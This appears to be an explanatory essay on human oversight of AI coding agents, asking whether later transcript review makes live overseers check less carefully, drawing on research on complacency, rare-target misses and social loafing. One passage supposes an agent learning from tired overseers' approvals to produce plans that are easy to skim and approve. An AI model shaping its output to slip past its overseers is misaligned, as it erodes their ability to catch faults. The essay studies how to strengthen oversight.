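In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 people, nearly all of them practising physicians, descriptions of a patient with a 50% chance of a blood clot in the lung. When the benefits of treatment were moderately large relative to its harms, 98% would treat, compared with 39% when the balance was worse. However, the calculated threshold for treating was below 50% in both versions, so by the formula everyone should have treated both times. If overseers are like these physicians, a review that justifies a small change in their threshold could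 produce a large one.

Incentives also affect how much effort people make. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 180 people had five minutes to classify distorted images, with an AI system suggesting an answer for each. People paid only for correct answers accepted the suggestion without trying the image themselves 50.5% of the time. Among those who also received a bonus for every image they solved correctly themselves, the rate was 13.0%. A third group could earn the bonus only on images where the AI system was unsure. They accepted 10% of suggestions on the images that carried the bonus and 45% on the rest.

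Participants only appeared to do much of the extra work. Those offered a bonus on every image chose to solve an image and then entered the AI system's answer at a rate of 45%, compared with 17% for those without a bonus. Some of this was honest agreement, but participants also said they did it for the money. Accuracy barely changed (64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with a bonus on every image and 65.3% with the targeted bonus).

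The physicians and the image classifiers both knew what they stood to gain and lose. An overseer of agents seldom knows how much harm the later review repairs, and a wrong guess can do more damage than having no review. Suppose the developer believes that her colleague repairs 60% of the harm when he actually repairs 8%. She stops reading closely, and faults do 4.6 minutes of harm per command. With no review, she would have read closely and lost 4.0 minutes per command, including the time spent reading. If she instead expects 8% and he repairs 60%, she wastes only 0.2 minutes per command. Experience may not correct her, because a reviewer who overlooks most of the faults she missed also reports few of them, and she may conclude that she missed few.

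In October 2026 Lijo tested how a false belief affects checking, using copies of Anthropic's Claude models as reviewers instead of people. Each reviewer received a short financial brief drafted by another AI model. The brief contained nine figures, at most one of them wrong, and the reviewer could look up the true values one line at a time. Lijo told the reviewer to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each undetected error as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine lines therefore took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 ÷ 600 minutes).

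Reviewers who were given the true error rate followed this arithmetic closely. When the rate was 2%, three in four checked nothing, and from 10% upwards they all checked every line. Lijo then gave reviewers drafts of which 30% were faulty, but told some reviewers that the rate was 3%. The misinformed reviewers made 7.2 fewer lookups on average than those who knew the true rate, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of their briefs, compared with none for the informed reviewers. Every reviewer that looked up a line exposing the error corrected it, so errors got through only because reviewers didn't look. Warning reviewers that the 3% rate was unverified barely helped. Of the 40 reviewers given this warning, 26 called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

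Lijo states that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. It also varied the error rate, not the promise of later review, but the two are interchangeable in the calculation because a tenfold lower error rate reduces the value of checking exactly as much as a review that repairs 90% of the harm. The experiment therefore shows what the argument predicts for a checker that knows its costs and acts on them. It is more relevant to companies that replace the live overseer with an AI reviewer than to the developer, who has no price list and may care about her work for other reasons.

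### The cost of being found out

The argument so far treats review only as a way to repair harm, but a reviewer who finds a miss also learns who approved it. *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2025) models this with tennis umpires whose calls a ball-tracking system can overrule. In the model, an umpire chooses how much attention to pay and how sure to be before calling a ball out. An overruled umpire feels relief that the right call stands in the end, but also embarrassment. If the embarrassment outweighs the relief, being overruled is worse for the umpire than an unnoticed mistake, so review gives the umpire more reason to avoid the mistake. The paper estimates that this is the case for one kind of mistake, wrongly calling a ball out.

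The developer's penalty might be a bad appraisal or an awkward conversation. Suppose she expects a penalty equivalent to 25 minutes per miss, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. The table adds this to the earlier figures, and then adds an expected penalty of 3 minutes for each needless stop.

| What the developer expects | Cost of a needless stop | Cost of a miss | Stop if the chance of a fault exceeds | Value of close reading per command |
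|---|---|---|---|---|
| No later review | 2 | 100 | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| Review repairs 60% of the harm | 2 | 40 | 4.8% | 0.8 |
| Same review, penalty for misses | 2 | 65 | 3.0% | 1.3 |
| Same review, penalties for misses and needless stops | 5 | 65 | 7.1% | 1.3 |

The penalty for misses makes close reading worth the minute it takes again, although she is still somewhat less strict than she would be with no review. An expected penalty of 60 would cancel the effect of the repairs. The fewer misses the reviewer finds, the harsher the actual penalty must be. If he finds 60% of them, an expected penalty of 25 requires a penalty of about 42 for each one found, but if he finds 8%, it requires more than 300. Few companies would punish a single approval that severely, so reviewing a small sample of transcripts is a weak deterrent unless people dislike being caught regardless of the penalty.

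If the review also penalises needless stops, her cut-off rises to 7.1%, higher than under a review with no penalties. She still has good reason to read closely, and more reason than the table shows if reading also helps her avoid some needless stops. But she will knowingly approve commands that she would otherwise have stopped. A manager who saw her misses rise might conclude that the safety net had made her careless, when the cause was the manager's complaints about delays.

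Companies also have to decide what to reward, and rewarding final outcomes works badly when reviewers are good. *Washed Out by the Crowd?* (Ye, 2026) presents a formal model in which later reviewers leave a share S of correct first decisions alone and fix a share R of mistaken ones. Effort that makes first decisions more accurate then raises the accuracy of final outcomes by only (S − R) times as much. With S = 98% and R = 60%, a developer whose close reading made her right 10 percentage points more often would improve final outcomes by 3.8 points. A bonus for good outcomes would then mostly reward her for the reviewers' work.

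Ye's alternative is to reward agreement between the first decision and the last. The overseer's effort raises the rate of agreement by (S + R − 1) times the gain in her accuracy, or 5.8 points here, and agreement is the better measure whenever reviewers repair more than half of mistakes. Agreement is useless as a measure if the reviewer trusts the overseer's approvals, because then the two decisions always match. A company could instead pay overseers for checking. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), such a reward leads more workers to check, but the people who copied the AI system's answers to collect a bonus show how easily a worker can earn it without checking anything.

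## Attention to automated systems that seldom fail

How much later review can change an overseer's attention depends on how attentive she is without it. People who supervise reliable machines often check them very little, which psychologists were studying long before AI agents existed. If a developer already approves most commands after a glance, later review can hardly make her less careful, but it might make her more careful.

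### Complacency, automation bias and declining vigilance

Automation complacency is the tendency to check an automated system less when it seldom fails. In *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, Prinzel (2002) cites an airliner that crashed on take-off from Detroit in 1987, killing 154 people. The crew had not used the checklist, which would have shown that the wings were not set correctly for take-off, and the system that should have warned them wasn't working. Prinzel blames the accident partly on complacent reliance on the aircraft's automation. But crews also forget checklists for other reasons, and it is hard to tell after a crash whether complacency was the cause.

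Automation bias, in which people overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm or follow a wrong recommendation, can lead to the same mistakes. So can the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch, with or without automation.

Suppose the developer approves a command that deletes the wrong directory. If she stopped reading commands because the last 200 were fine and she had emails to answer, that is complacency. If she read the command, had doubts, and approved it because the agent described the directory as unused, that is automation bias. If she was in her third hour of approving requests and would have reviewed a human colleague's commands just as badly, the likely cause is the vigilance decrement, and a break would help more than a better agent.

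*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, describes attention as central to both complacency and automation bias. Other tasks compete with the automated one, and people look at whichever seems to need them more. The review concludes that both problems affect experts as well as beginners, that practice alone doesn't remove complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. A company therefore probably can't solve the problem by telling developers to read more carefully. Later review of transcripts might achieve more, because it can change the consequences for developers who read carelessly.

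### Constant and varying reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiments. Forty people operated a simple flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

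Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe an experiment with this design in more detail in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Twenty-four adults each supervised four dials, with 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. Normally a red light came on and the system corrected the fault within four seconds. When the system failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted and press a key.

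For some participants the system handled 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block, and for others it handled 9 of 16 in every block. For the rest it alternated between 14 and 9. Average reliability was therefore about 72% in both the constant and the varying conditions. The two conditions did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but in every later block people with the varying system caught more of the faults that the system missed. After 40 minutes they caught more than 80% of them, while people with a constant system still caught few. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, people who had used a constant system improved but didn't catch up with the others.

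The researchers explain this with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People form an early impression of how good a system is and, if nothing disturbs that impression, stop reconsidering it. If the system keeps getting better and worse, their impression never settles.

The lapse in attention also seems to require competing tasks. When Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people only the dials to watch, the participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. Moving the dials to the centre of the screen doesn't help much, however. Prinzel describes a 1997 replication that did this, and people still missed failures of a constantly reliable system.

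A drifting pointer is easy to overlook, but the developer can't entirely overlook a permission request, because Claude Code waits for her answer. She can still answer it without reading it. She may also have several agents running while she works on something else. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) prepared for the Australian government, calls the result "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster than people can review them and scrutiny declines well before anything visibly goes wrong. The report suggests comparing what overseers catch under their normal workload with what they catch when they have enough time. If the developer catches far more with enough time, she is overloaded, and the promise of later review won't give her more time.

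These experiments also suggest how a review that corrects mistakes could make complacency worse. If the colleague restores deleted directories without telling the developer, the agent will seem to her never to fail. Telling her about each repair would show her that it sometimes does, which may keep her from assuming it is reliable. Nobody appears to have tested this with agents, but reporting repairs to the person who approved the action takes little effort.

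### When faults are rare

People are bad at finding rare things even without automation. In a simulated baggage-screening task, the share of weapons they missed quadrupled when only 1% of bags held one.

Real faults can be much rarer than that. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by players of a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of this gap may be because players had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like. Overseers also have little chance to learn what an agent's rarest faults look like.

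Some of these misses are slips that people could correct themselves. Fleck and Mitroff found in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that people respond faster when targets are rare and miss many of them, but seldom miss them if they can correct their previous response. Someone who has clicked "approve" 200 times may click it again and immediately realise that she shouldn't have. A delay of a few seconds before a destructive command runs would let her cancel it, whereas a transcript review a week later would happen after the command had run.

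Feedback from a later review might make the rare-target effect worse. Caruso and colleagues discuss experiments in which people who were told after every decision whether they were right became more reluctant to report a rare target than people who were told nothing. Most of the feedback confirmed that they had been right to report nothing. When people had to spot road hazards, the effect appeared only if they received feedback. But in a search of mammograms, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report cancer.

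The effect of a review therefore depends partly on what it reports. The developer may conclude that she can approve more if a weekly message tells her that 199 of her 200 approvals were fine, but she may become stricter if it lists only the one that went wrong. These experiments gave feedback on single images within seconds or after a block of trials, so their results may not apply to a weekly report on an agent's work.

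Seeded faults may help by making targets less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and one display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 displays with known answers and feedback to 250 ordinary ones improved detection in the ordinary displays without a significant rise in false alarms. In follow-up experiments, the benefit depended on how closely the added targets resembled the real ones, and seemed to come from a belief that targets were common, not from the feedback. So seeding fake deletions might help the developer spot real deletions but not a leaked password.

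Becker and colleagues also mention an experiment by Miyazaki in which people were video-recorded while they searched, much as an overseer's actions are recorded in a transcript. Recording improved their detection overall but didn't reduce the rare-target effect. If this holds for overseers, knowing they are recorded might help them catch more faults of every kind, but they might still miss the rarest ones most often.

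### Hidden faults in a coding agent's work

The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues comes closer to the developer's job. Each of the 36 participants completed two tasks in which the agent's code was correct, two in which it had a visible fault, and two in which it had a hidden fault. Code with a visible fault failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

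In one task, for example, the agent had to add up the charges on gym members' accounts, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants repaired 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which the researchers had results (39%). The rate varied widely by fault. Participants repaired the refund problem in 9 of 12 cases, but only 1 of 12 repaired a timetable that merged back-to-back classes into one. The 39% therefore depends as much on which faults the researchers chose as on how well people oversee agents. The rate also rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones.

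People who missed a fault were usually confident that the code was correct. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. This is a problem for a system in which overseers mark doubtful actions for a later reviewer. If they had marked only work they felt unsure about, they would have marked at most nine of these 43 faulty solutions, and the reviewer would have had to find the rest unaided.

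Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants repaired one hidden fault and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. They gave these ratings after finishing, so finding a fault may have made them feel thorough. Participants also took longer on tasks where they dealt with the fault, and they spent 62% of that time not typing, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. Someone who reads the transcript later could mistake these pauses for inactivity.

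A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. When a hidden fault came straight after a visible failure, participants repaired it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they repaired it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). This seems to be weak evidence that complacency returns after a single success. Each participant had the same order of tasks in both rounds, so the comparison is between 12 people and six others. The 9.1% is also suspiciously low. If the effect of the visible failure had simply worn off, these six should have repaired about 39%, the rate among participants who had not yet met a visible failure in that round.

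### Feedback or practice

The result most relevant to later review is the improvement between rounds, from 27.8% of hidden faults repaired to 51.4%. If seeing their first results caused it, a company could make overseers better by returning the findings of its reviews to them. But practice could also explain it, and three other things had changed by the second round:

- Participants had learned that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.
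- They could expect another set of results at the end.
- They might have noticed the order of the tasks and guessed where the next hidden fault would be.

Of these, only the expectation of more results resembles a promise of later review, and the experiment had no comparison group that could isolate that expectation's effect.

In the second round, people didn't check more often, but their checks produced evidence of the fault more often (57% of the time, up from 42%). When they had the evidence, they recognised the fault in 19 of 20 cases, up from 11 of 15. Roughly half of the improvement in recognising faults therefore came from finding evidence more often and half from reading it correctly, though the numbers are too small for this split to be more than a rough guide. Reading the evidence correctly seems more like a result of learning than of trying harder, but people who try harder may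 also read more carefully.

Confidence barely changed. On tasks with hidden faults, it averaged 4.17 out of 5 in the first round and 4.09 in the second, and it predicted whether people had found the fault no better than before. Feedback may therefore improve an overseer's decisions without making her better at telling which ones a reviewer should check.

There is also reason to doubt that real reviews would have the same effect. A third of the tasks contained a hidden fault, so participants learned from the results that hidden faults were common. If an agent goes wrong only once in a thousand actions, the developer would learn from its results that faults are rare, and the experiments on rare targets suggest that this could make her miss more of them.

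A larger experiment could separate the effect of practice from that of feedback by showing results to only half of the participants. If the rate in the second round stayed at 27.8% without feedback and reached 51.4% with it, about 64 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming one hidden fault per person in that round. If practice alone raised the rate to 40%, each group would need about 300. To isolate the effect of promising a review, the experiment would need another group who expect to see their results but receive them only at the end.

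### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Complacency can set in within 20 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a slower decline follows, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer." They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a system takes over more of the work, people practise it less and know less about what is going on, so they are least prepared to step in when the system fails. An overseer of agents who no longer writes code may eventually lose the ability to recognise bad code.

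The distinction matters for later review because an inattentive overseer can recover when she has a reason to look, as people in the flight simulation partly did when the automation stopped. Fear of a bad score won't restore the skill of an overseer who has lost it. She would need explanations of what she missed, or regular practice at the work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such practice, along with breaks and rotation between tasks.

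The claim comes from a position paper, which doesn't measure the same overseers over time. Some of its evidence comes from other activities, such as essay writing, where an early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model. In the coding experiment, people with more experience of AI agents were no worse at repairing hidden faults, but this is weak evidence against the claim because the study compared 36 people at a single point in time. Success at these repairs was strongly associated with programming skill, which is some evidence for the claim. If using agents makes programmers rusty, as one person in the team's preliminary interviews reported, their oversight will probably suffer.

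Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that an agent takes actions, and that following its plan as it unfolds is much harder than judging a document returned by a search engine. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

They also warn of a feedback loop. If a company treats approvals as evidence that an agent did well and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn from a tired overseer's approvals to produce plans that are easy to skim and approve. The next overseer then has even less reason to stop and think. Reviewers could interrupt this loop by checking approvals before the company uses them for training. This would help the next version of the agent even when the review came too late to repair the original damage.

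### When checking less is sensible

Skipping a check can be a sensible decision rather than a lapse of attention. If 1% of commands are faulty, close reading can take more time than it saves, as in the earlier calculation. The 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when an agent had been doing well. One participant in the experiment said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem worth more effort, so people might find more faults in work that matters to them. The researchers accept that limited checking can be reasonable, but they worry that people decide how much to check from weak evidence, such as code that looks plausible and passes basic tests.

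People who divide their attention sensibly should watch an unreliable system more closely than a reliable one. There was no evidence of this in the 1992 flight experiment. Participants whose system left them seven faults every ten minutes did not detect a significantly larger share than those whose system left them two, even though a glance at the dials was more than three times as likely to reveal a fault. However, the groups were small, and the researchers had told everyone to focus on steering and fuel without saying how much a missed fault would matter, so participants may have thought they were following instructions when they neglected the dials.

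To decide how closely to read commands, the developer needs to know how often her agent gets them wrong. Her own experience is a poor guide because she doesn't see the faults she misses, but later review could provide the figure. In the earlier example without repairs, close reading is worthwhile if more than 2.5% of commands are faulty. If a thorough reviewer checks a random sample of 120 commands the agent has proposed and finds no faults, the developer can be about 95% confident that the agent's fault rate is below 2.5%. She could then reasonably read routine commands less closely, while still closely reading any that could do unusually serious or irreversible harm. She would need a new sample whenever the company changed the model behind the agent.

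## Effort when another person will check the same work

A colleague who reads a sample of transcripts can tell the developer how often her agent goes wrong. But he is also a second person checking the same work, and people who share a task sometimes engage in social loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) defines social loafing as putting less effort into a task in a team than into the same task alone.

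The first evidence came from rope-pulling experiments. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, recounts results that the French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann published in 1913. Pairs pulled 7% less hard than their separate strengths would predict, and groups of eight pulled 51% less hard. Some of that loss may occur because people in a group don't all pull at the same moment. But in a 1974 experiment by Ingham and colleagues, people also pulled less hard when they wrongly believed that others were pulling with them, so motivation must explain part of the loss.

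People loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner is good at the task, and when their own work duplicates the partner's. If the task matters to them and the partner seems weak, they may instead work harder than they would alone, which psychologists call social compensation. Later review of the transcript duplicates the developer's work, which encourages loafing, but it also shows the colleague what she approved, which discourages it.

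### Parallel and sequential checks

Two people can check the same work in parallel, as when two developers watch one agent at the same time, or sequentially, with one finishing before the other starts. A sequential second check is blind if the second person can't see the first person's verdicts. Later review is sequential, with the live overseer checking first and the transcript reviewer second. It is usually not blind, because the reviewer can see which actions the overseer approved.

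Companies add a second checker because two people should catch more faults than one. If one person catches 70% of faults, two who work independently should catch 91% (1 − 0.3²). If both put in less effort because someone else is also checking, the pair still catches more than one person working alone, unless each person's catch rate falls by about a third, to 45%. When the checkers are better, a smaller drop cancels the benefit. If a lone checker catches 89% of faults, the second person adds nothing once each person's catch rate falls by a quarter, to about 67%.

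### Watching automation beside a partner

Experiments on parallel checking at the Technical University of Berlin produced losses of about that size. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered chemicals and changed the coolant by themselves, and they also monitored an automated process, either alone or with a partner. To verify one of the system's diagnoses, they had to open two readings and compare them with the diagnosis.

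In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey gave 36 people 144 automated diagnoses each to check over 48 minutes. People working alone fully checked 112 of them on average, and people with a partner checked 85. The gap widened during the session, as those working alone gradually checked more and those with a partner checked less. Together, the two members of a pair covered 125 diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person alone. The automation never failed, so the experiment could not measure how often people missed failures.

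*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), also by Cymek, measured both in two further experiments. People who had a partner and knew that only the team's performance would count found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Their combined performance as a pair was no better than one person's. A third group also had partners but expected individual feedback after the experiment. They monitored about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) had reported the same pattern in an earlier experiment with 46 people.

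Members of the third group received no feedback while they were working but expected it, as an overseer might expect a scoring review. This expectation only brought them back to the level of people working alone, so it doesn't follow that a developer who already works alone would become more careful if she expected a score.

The partner in these experiments is also a poor model of the transcript reviewer. He sat at the next workstation and was equally responsible for catching each failure when it happened, whereas the developer's colleague reads the transcript days later, after the command has run.

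### The first of two checkers

Bertović tested how expecting a later check affects the first checker's performance. Her 29 participants, mostly trainees in materials testing, looked for signs of defects in ultrasonic images of copper parts for canisters that will hold spent nuclear fuel. They did the task twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing that a partner would repeat the work after them. They performed equally well both times.

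This is weak evidence that the first checker doesn't relax. Participants missed only about one of 37 indications in either condition, so the task may have been too easy to reveal a small loss of effort. Everyone also did both versions, and may have carried on in the second as they had in the first. But the results were anonymous, so fear of personal criticism can't easily explain why people kept working.

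Cymek and Manzey (2022) used the chemical plant again, but had two people do the quality check one after the other. According to Cymek's later account, the people who checked first didn't loaf, whether or not their partner would see their verdicts. The people who checked second didn't loaf either when they couldn't see the first person's verdicts.

Cymek's own 2024 experiments removed the competing tasks. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, hidden in visual noise among similar Fs. One image in ten contained a target, with 36 targets in all. The images were blurred except where the participant moved a small sharpening window, so Cymek could record how much of each image people inspected and for how long. A frame around the images changed colour if they took too long. Their partners were fictional, though participants had to log in "together" and wait for each other.

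In the first experiment, the second check was blind. Twenty people worked alone, 19 inspected first in a team and 21 inspected second. The teams knew that only their joint result would count. The groups did not differ significantly in the time they took, the area they inspected or the number of targets they found. Out of every nine targets, people working alone found 3.6 on average, first inspectors 4.5 and second inspectors 4.1. The combined finds of a first and a second inspector covered 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one person working alone. Two independent solo inspectors would have found about 64%.

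The second experiment is closer to transcript review because the first inspectors knew that a partner would see their marks. Second inspectors saw marks that Cymek had scripted for an imaginary partner. He marked every target correctly in the first 240 images, then missed all nine targets in the last 80, as if he had become tired.

| Position (19 people each) | Seconds per image | Targets found in the last 80 images (of 9) | False alarms in 320 images |
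|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7.62 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| First | 8.89 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Second | 7.02 | 3.05 | 0.42 |

First inspectors spent 17% longer on each image than people working alone. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .072), so it only hints at extra effort, but it is no sign that they slackened.

Cymek chose her sample sizes to detect large differences between groups, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't by itself rule out a small loss of effort. But the statistics for the whole session imply, with 95% confidence, that first inspectors found between 0.3 fewer and 2.0 more targets in every nine than people working alone, who found 3.5. A loss of more than about a tenth is therefore unlikely, and a loss of a quarter, as in the 2018 experiments, is very unlikely. The blind experiment also showed a gain, of almost the same size, which makes a hidden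 loss even less likely.

First inspectors may have found more targets because they lowered their threshold for marking a spot, not because they became better at telling targets from noise. They also raised more false alarms, as would happen with a lower threshold, though the increase was not significant. A first inspector who knows that a partner will check her marks might reasonably mark a doubtful spot and let the partner remove the mark. This kind of deferral would be harmless because it draws the partner's attention to the doubt. A developer who silently approves a doubtful command is also deferring to her colleague, but without a mark to show the colleague where the doubt was.

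People loafed when they worked at the same time as a partner but not when they worked before one, and it is unclear why. The 2022 experiments also had competing tasks, and in the blind 2024 experiment also only the team was judged, so neither feature can explain the difference by itself. Perhaps people feel more responsible when nobody else is checking at that moment. If so, a developer who alone can stop a command is less likely to loaf than either of two developers who watch the same agent.

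### The second of two checkers

In these experiments, the person who checked second and could see the earlier verdicts relaxed more often than the person who checked first. The safety-net argument instead predicts that the live overseer, who checks first, will relax because someone will check after her.

Cymek's second inspectors spent 21% less time per image than her first inspectors (p = .007). They also raised far fewer false alarms than the first inspectors or people working alone. They were only 8% faster than people working alone and found almost as many of the nine unmarked targets, and neither difference was significant. The experiment therefore showed that people work differently in the two positions, but it did not demonstrate social loafing, strictly defined, in the second position.

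People reduced their effort more when they had other things to do. In the non-blind version of Cymek and Manzey's chemical-plant experiments, second checkers checked substantially less and found fewer defects, and they didn't put the effort they saved into their other tasks. A colleague who reviews transcripts between meetings is in a similar position, as a second checker with other work to do.

The second checker's effort depends a lot on how good the first checker appears to be. In a 1997 study by Conte and Jacobs, which Cymek describes, people checking a document spent less time and missed more errors if a highly reliable person had already reviewed it, but not if the first reviewer was less reliable. In Bertović's second experiment, 55 people received another inspector's report on the copper parts, which contained 13 errors. Telling some of them that this inspector had years of experience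 made no difference. Participants found defects missing from the report, and only five rated the inspector's work above their own. Bertović interprets this as social compensation, but nobody did the same task alone, so the experiment can't show whether they worked harder than usual.

A reviewer may also pay less attention without spending less time. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a robot had apparently inspected and marked. The robot was right for three-quarters of the session and then missed five defects. On average, students working alone found 4.2 of these five, and those working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups searched for about as long and uncovered about as much of each board. The researchers suspect that the students working after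 the robot looked at the defects without taking them in.

If a reviewer who read every transcript closely would spot the problem in 80% of those where the overseer had missed one, a proportional loss of that size would lower his rate to 62%. The share he overlooks would nearly double, from 20% to 38%, and the timestamps on his work might show nothing unusual.

The robot experiment also applies to the live overseer when software screens an agent's actions before she sees them, because she is then checking after the software as well as before her colleague. If she can see that the software has marked a command as safe, she has a reason to relax that is unrelated to later review. An experiment on the effect of promising later review would need to keep this screening the same for everyone.

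### Why a second checker relaxes

People's effort may depend more on what they know about their partner than on whether they check first or second. In Cymek's study, the second inspectors watched their partner mark target after target correctly, while the first inspectors never saw their partner's work and so had no evidence that he would catch what they missed.

Faults are also rarer in the work the second checker sees, because the first checker has already dealt with many of them. In the worked example, 5% of the agent's actions were faulty, but only 1.7% of those the overseer approved (15 of 870). A better overseer would make the remaining faults even rarer and easier to miss. Cymek's second inspectors had no new targets to find in the first 240 images, so their speed and their reluctance to add marks may reflect what they had learned about the images as well as a loss of motivation.

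When two people check the same work, each can easily overestimate how carefully the other checks it. A developer may approve a doubtful command because her colleague will look at it later, and he may pass over the same command because she approved it. If he never sees how uncertain she was, her approval looks to him like the result of a careful check.

### Blind second checks

A blind second checker can't see the first checker's marks, so he can't rely on her judgments or learn that she is usually right. He also sees the faults she caught, so faults are as common for him as they were for her. The 2022 and 2024 experiments found no loafing among blind second checkers.

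Other studies also favour keeping checks separate. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, had 198 people work in pairs to find misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. In breast screening, where two radiologists often read the same mammogram, *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that readers who can't see a colleague's decision detect more cancers than readers who can. Those readers also call more women back for further tests, so a lower threshold for recall may explain part of the difference.

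Blinding may have a drawback, however. In Cymek's experiments, the blind and non-blind teams did about equally well overall, finding 70% and 67% of the targets in the last 80 images. The second inspectors did a little less when they could see their partner's marks, but the first inspectors did a little more when they knew their partner would see theirs. Developers might not take that extra care if the review permanently hid their decisions.

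It should be possible to keep both benefits by hiding her decisions only at first. The colleague would judge each command before seeing her decision, then compare the two and discuss any differences with her. She would know in advance about the comparison. None of these experiments tried this arrangement.

To hide the developer's decisions from the reviewer, the software would have to cut the transcript at each permission request, including the ones she refused, and ask him what he would do. Deleting the word "approved" isn't enough, because the next entry shows that the command ran. Cutting the transcript would give the reviewer the same information the developer had, without revealing the outcome, which would also make it fairer to compare her decisions with his. But he can't repair damage he can't see, so a review meant to correct mistakes needs a second pass through the full transcript.

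### Double checks at work

Outside the laboratory, the record of double checks is mixed. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed nine studies from aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology, and none found that two people detected errors better than one. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since pairs did better in Cymek's 2018 experiments when people expected individual feedback, and again in 2024. The results may differ partly because of how much one person leaves for another to find. A solo inspector in the mammogram task found only 40% of the targets, while a solo operator in the 2016 chemical plant checked 78% of the diagnoses.

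Hospitals have the most experience with this, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found insufficient evidence that double checking leads to fewer errors than a single check. But many of these second checks are not independent. Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. According to Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024), the nurses followed the double-checking rule more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were truly independent. Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026) describes the second nurse coming into the middle of someone else's task, looking at the same vial and confirming what she has just heard.

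In *Independent double checks*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices acknowledges that hospitals often misuse and overuse double checks, but still supports using them selectively and properly. Even a proper double check may help only some nurses. In a randomised simulation that Patient Safety Learning summarises in *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), independent double checks helped experienced nurses find errors but did not help early-career nurses.

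For transcript review, the hospital evidence is mainly a reason to worry that the reviewer won't check carefully. A company that requires a colleague to sign off on every transcript will probably get the signatures, but it would have to plant faults among the approved actions to find out whether the colleague is checking them.

### From inspection tasks to AI agents

The finding that first checkers don't slacken is reassuring about the developer. In one respect, they had more reason to relax than she does, so slackening should have been more likely in the laboratory. Their partner was supposed to inspect every image, and nothing bad could happen in the meantime. Her colleague reads perhaps one transcript in ten and may find that he can't undo the damage.

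But participants also had little to gain by relaxing. Cymek's sessions lasted about an hour and paid a fixed €20, and participants had nothing else to do. The developer has other work, and every command she doesn't read leaves her more time for it. The 2022 experiments included competing tasks, which makes their result for the first position more relevant to her, but those participants were also doing an unfamiliar job for a short time.

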